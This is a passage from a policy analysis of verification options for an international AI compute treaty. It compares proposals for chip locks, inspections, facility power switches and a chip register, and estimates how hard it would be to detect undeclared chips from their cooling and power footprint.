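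They also adapt offline licensing for a treaty. A small, known group of the state's own chips would approve the licences, and the verifier would watch all communication with that group. The verifier would learn of every renewal, so licence requests would reveal hidden chips. But it couldn't refuse a renewal, so no rival could use the licences to shut the chips down. However, the lock still has to work on chips that no inspector can see. A state hiding 10,000 chips in a secret building can attack them as openly as a smuggler can, even though it is a covert adversary in every other respect.

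Baker and colleagues mostly leave enforcement out of their study, but they note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach. A treaty could treat tampering the same way, though this is an inference from their point.

### From inspection to custody

The Oxford Martin report, by Harack and colleagues, and the survey by Scher and Thiergart both rely heavily on access to buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both include on-site inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections, along with checks on and off the chip. Scher and Thiergart's survey gives negotiators up to a hundred measures to choose from, including off-switches and export controls. Choosing a measure does not settle how secure the hardware must be, because the same off-switch could be a backup in an inspected building or the only restraint on a chip that has gone missing.

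Neither report sets a limit on computation, so their hardware requirements are hard to compare with those of a complete treaty. A verifier who needs to find a run of 10²⁷ operations can tolerate far more undetected tampering than one who needs to find a run of 10²⁴.

MIRI's draft sets very low limits. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the development of more dangerous AI while keeping today's safe applications available. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Monitoring begins at 10²² operations, or at a group of chips equal to 16 H100s.

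At the rate assumed earlier, the state with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Inspectors who visited every quarter, or even every day, could arrive after a forbidden run had finished. The draft therefore gathers chips into monitored facilities, which none of the other seven proposals does. In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, inspectors initially have continuous access, helped by cameras, power readings and repeated computations. If they can't verify what some chips are doing, those chips are switched off and the inspectors check that they stay off. As a last resort, somebody can cut the power to the whole building.

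A power switch in a guarded building does much the same job as an off-switch in a chip, but it doesn't need a secure chip and is easy for both sides to understand. However, it works only while the state lets inspectors stay, and a state can quickly withdraw that permission, as North Korea did when it expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002.

The draft treaty also covers countries that do not join. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it includes export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment and restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. Members would be treaty parties under close inspection, while outsiders would be unwilling buyers. A chip sold to a member and then smuggled to an outsider would move from the first setting to the second, but the power switch would stay with the member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

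### Where the settings mix

Some proposals apply a single security standard both to controls among treaty partners and to controls against unwilling buyers. A reader who misses the shift between these settings can misjudge how secure the controls must be in either one.

CNAS puts export enforcement first among the uses of its mechanisms, but it accepts tamper-evident chips only where inspections are possible, and unwilling buyers may not allow them. Its advice to start with the easier buyers removes much of this tension. Its estimate of 18 months to four years for developing adequate protection is ambiguous, because "adequate" could refer to buyers who allow inspections or to those who don't. The lower figure seems more plausible for chips under inspection and the upper figure for chips that must resist tampering without it, but CNAS does not divide the estimate this way.

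The first FlexHEG report, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, calls for an enclosure that can resist tampering even by a state. The second, by Petrie and Aarne, argues that security need only be strong enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. Both standards can be correct, because the device needs more protection when it restrains a state that has openly broken its promises than when it only verifies that a state is keeping them. But a government that read only the first report might conclude that no treaty can begin until the stronger enclosure exists.

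Ansari recommends his IAEA-like standard for governance hardware in general, but the sentence explaining the analogy refers only to "a signatory", which leaves out buyers under an export ban.

Ansari's categories don't separate treaty partners from unwilling buyers. He rates 20 mechanisms for their usefulness in domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. He has no separate category for export controls, so he places them under bilateral agreements and describes the current American controls as a unilateral version of such an agreement. He rates remote disablement highly for the bilateral setting, but under unilateral controls it would have to withstand any tampering by the buyer.

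Tamper evidence is also too low a standard for part of Ansari's own treaty design. He counts hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty, but tamper evidence would not keep them working after a state had left the treaty.

Ansari's finding that treaties depend on the least mature mechanisms is also too broad. It holds for on-chip metering, proofs of training and FlexHEGs. But he also rates physical inspection and power monitoring as strong fits for a treaty, and inspectors could use both today, at least to detect large facilities and count what is in them. The gap between what a treaty needs and what is ready is widest when the treaty relies on chips to do work that people on site could do.

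### Finding undeclared chips

All of this concerns chips that somebody can find. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips would be the first task to become unmanageable. Koopmanschap also co-wrote one of the eight proposals they compare.

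Their case depends largely on cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, all of which ends up as heat, and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

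A satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer showed the same pattern. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

The table combines these findings with the time that hidden chips would need to exceed two possible limits, at the rate assumed earlier.

| Hidden H100s | Power | How detectable, without deliberate concealment | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
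|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive features outside | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks like many ordinary buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable by satellite | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | 7 hours | 29 days |

A hidden site small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, a site that looks like a small hospital from above could exceed the limit in a month. The danger may justify a very low limit, but enforcing it would require a detection ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

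Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can fully rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100s, although hiding one would be difficult. Sales records help set an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is still a large number, but one owner is unlikely to have them all.

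The conclusion depends partly on a 10-megawatt boundary that comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, which is where most of the difficulties with trusted hardware arise. Their confidence about declared chips depends on inspectors being able to shut down a building as a last resort, which assumes the state keeps cooperating.

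They also argue that a lower limit doesn't in itself weaken control of declared chips, because inspectors monitor every chip individually. But under Shavit's random sampling, a lower limit makes control much more expensive. To detect a run of 10²⁴ operations among 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 chips a year instead of 60. It may then be cheaper to keep people in the building, as MIRI's draft does.

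### How much hardening is worthwhile

If hidden chips are the easiest way to cheat, making declared chips harder to alter may add little security. In the example with a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, raising the chance of detecting tampering at declared sites from 90% to 99% would not change the state's best option. This conclusion about chip security follows from combining Baker and colleagues' reasoning about weak points with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings, though neither group draws it.

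Declared chips still need protection. A secret data centre is expensive and takes time to build, so a state wouldn't bother with one if it could safely alter the chips it already had. Protection at declared sites is worth improving until altering those chips is about as unattractive as hiding others. Beyond that point, better protection is mainly worthwhile if it also covers chips that disappear.

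A lock on every new chip could do that. But at a secret site with no inspectors, the lock would have to be as secure as an export control, and treaty partners would have to accept the risk of sabotage that comes with it. The lock would not affect chips already hidden when the treaty began.

Such a lock may also arrive too late to rely on. CNAS's estimates imply that if work began in January 2027, the lock would be developed and deployed between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Chipmaking is now concentrated in a few firms, which makes it possible to impose a mechanism on nearly all new chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough judgements, but they leave little room for delay.

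Tracking new chips is a less demanding way to keep them from disappearing. The supply chain that makes export controls possible also gives inspectors only a few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Any hidden chips would age and fail without being replaced, although better algorithms might let their owner do more with the chips that still worked.

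They caution against moving all research money into detection, since progress there may be harder than on the other two tasks. A register of chips and owners avoids that difficulty by recording chips before anyone hides them. Ansari rates such a register as feasible in the near term. Governments could start one before agreeing on a treaty or choosing a lock, and inspectors would then have fewer chips to search for later.
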